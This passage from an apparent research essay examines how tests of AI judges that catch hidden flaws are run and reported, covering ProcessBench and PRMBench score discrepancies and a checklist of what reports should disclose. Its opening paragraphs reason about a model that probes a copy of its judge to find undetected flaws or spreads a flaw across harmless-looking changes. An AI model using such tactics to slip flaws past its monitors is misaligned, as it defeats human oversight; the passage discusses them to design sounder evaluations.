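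An average detection rate can still be very misleading about a model like this. Suppose a judge catches 90% of hidden flaws. If the model can try 20 different flaws on a copy of the judge, and the results are independent, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one that the judge misses. If the model can't test flaws first and hides one in each of 20 pieces of work, the judge is almost certain to catch at least one. A realistic test would therefore have to give whoever inserts the errors the same access to the judge that the model would have.

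It would also need flaws that span several parts of the work. McAleese and colleagues point out that real bugs can be spread over many lines and that they didn't investigate this case. A model trying to hide a flaw could make several changes that each look harmless alone. Most of the insertion methods we have looked at change only one place.

### What a test report should disclose

Small details of a test can matter as much as the choice of errors. On ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues give the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview a score of 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. On PRMBench, GPT-4o leads by 66.8 to 63.6. This looks like another reversal between natural and inserted errors, but QwQ's ProcessBench score comes from a majority vote over eight attempts, whereas GPT-4o had one. With a single attempt, QwQ averages only 49.1, and GPT-4o leads on both benchmarks. (GPT-4o also inserted the PRMBench errors,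 which could have helped or hurt it there.)

Song and colleagues give another process reward model, Skywork-PRM-7B, a PRMBench score of 65.1 in their main results and 36.2 in a later analysis. Pala and colleagues repeat the lower figure. The higher score would put the model near the top of the ranking and the lower one at the bottom. The model gives each step a number, so a tester has to choose a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. When it got the lower score, the model accepted only 30% of the correct steps, which suggests a badly chosen cut-off. Zheng and colleagues report that they chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the school problems and used it for all four parts of ProcessBench.

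Scores copied from other papers also need a warning. Pala and colleagues used process reward models to guide another model through maths problems. They report that their own model, PathFinder, beat the best competitor by 48.3 to 46.8 on average over six collections, with each scoring higher on three. PathFinder's lead depends on one collection, where every version of it scored at least 53.5 and no competitor scored above 41.5. The competitors' results came from an earlier paper, so a difference in the test setup could easily explain the gap.

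For a reader to judge what a score means, a test report should give at least:

- how the errors arose, with the full instructions if a person or model inserted them;
- which model wrote the responses, and whether it is related to the judge or supplied any of the judge's training data;
- how many candidate errors the tester discarded and why, including any rule that kept only errors a particular model missed;
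- the number of errors of each type and severity, the number per response, and the detection rate for each type;
- false alarm rates on untouched responses and, for inserted errors, on harmlessly edited ones;
- who decided whether a finding matched the reference error, by what rule, and how often a second marker agreed;
- the judge's prompt, cut-off and number of attempts, and which scores come from other papers.

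It should also include a random sample of the responses with their reference errors, drawn from the whole set. Hand-picked examples would hide items like the broken Turkish answers that Ballı found only by reading them.
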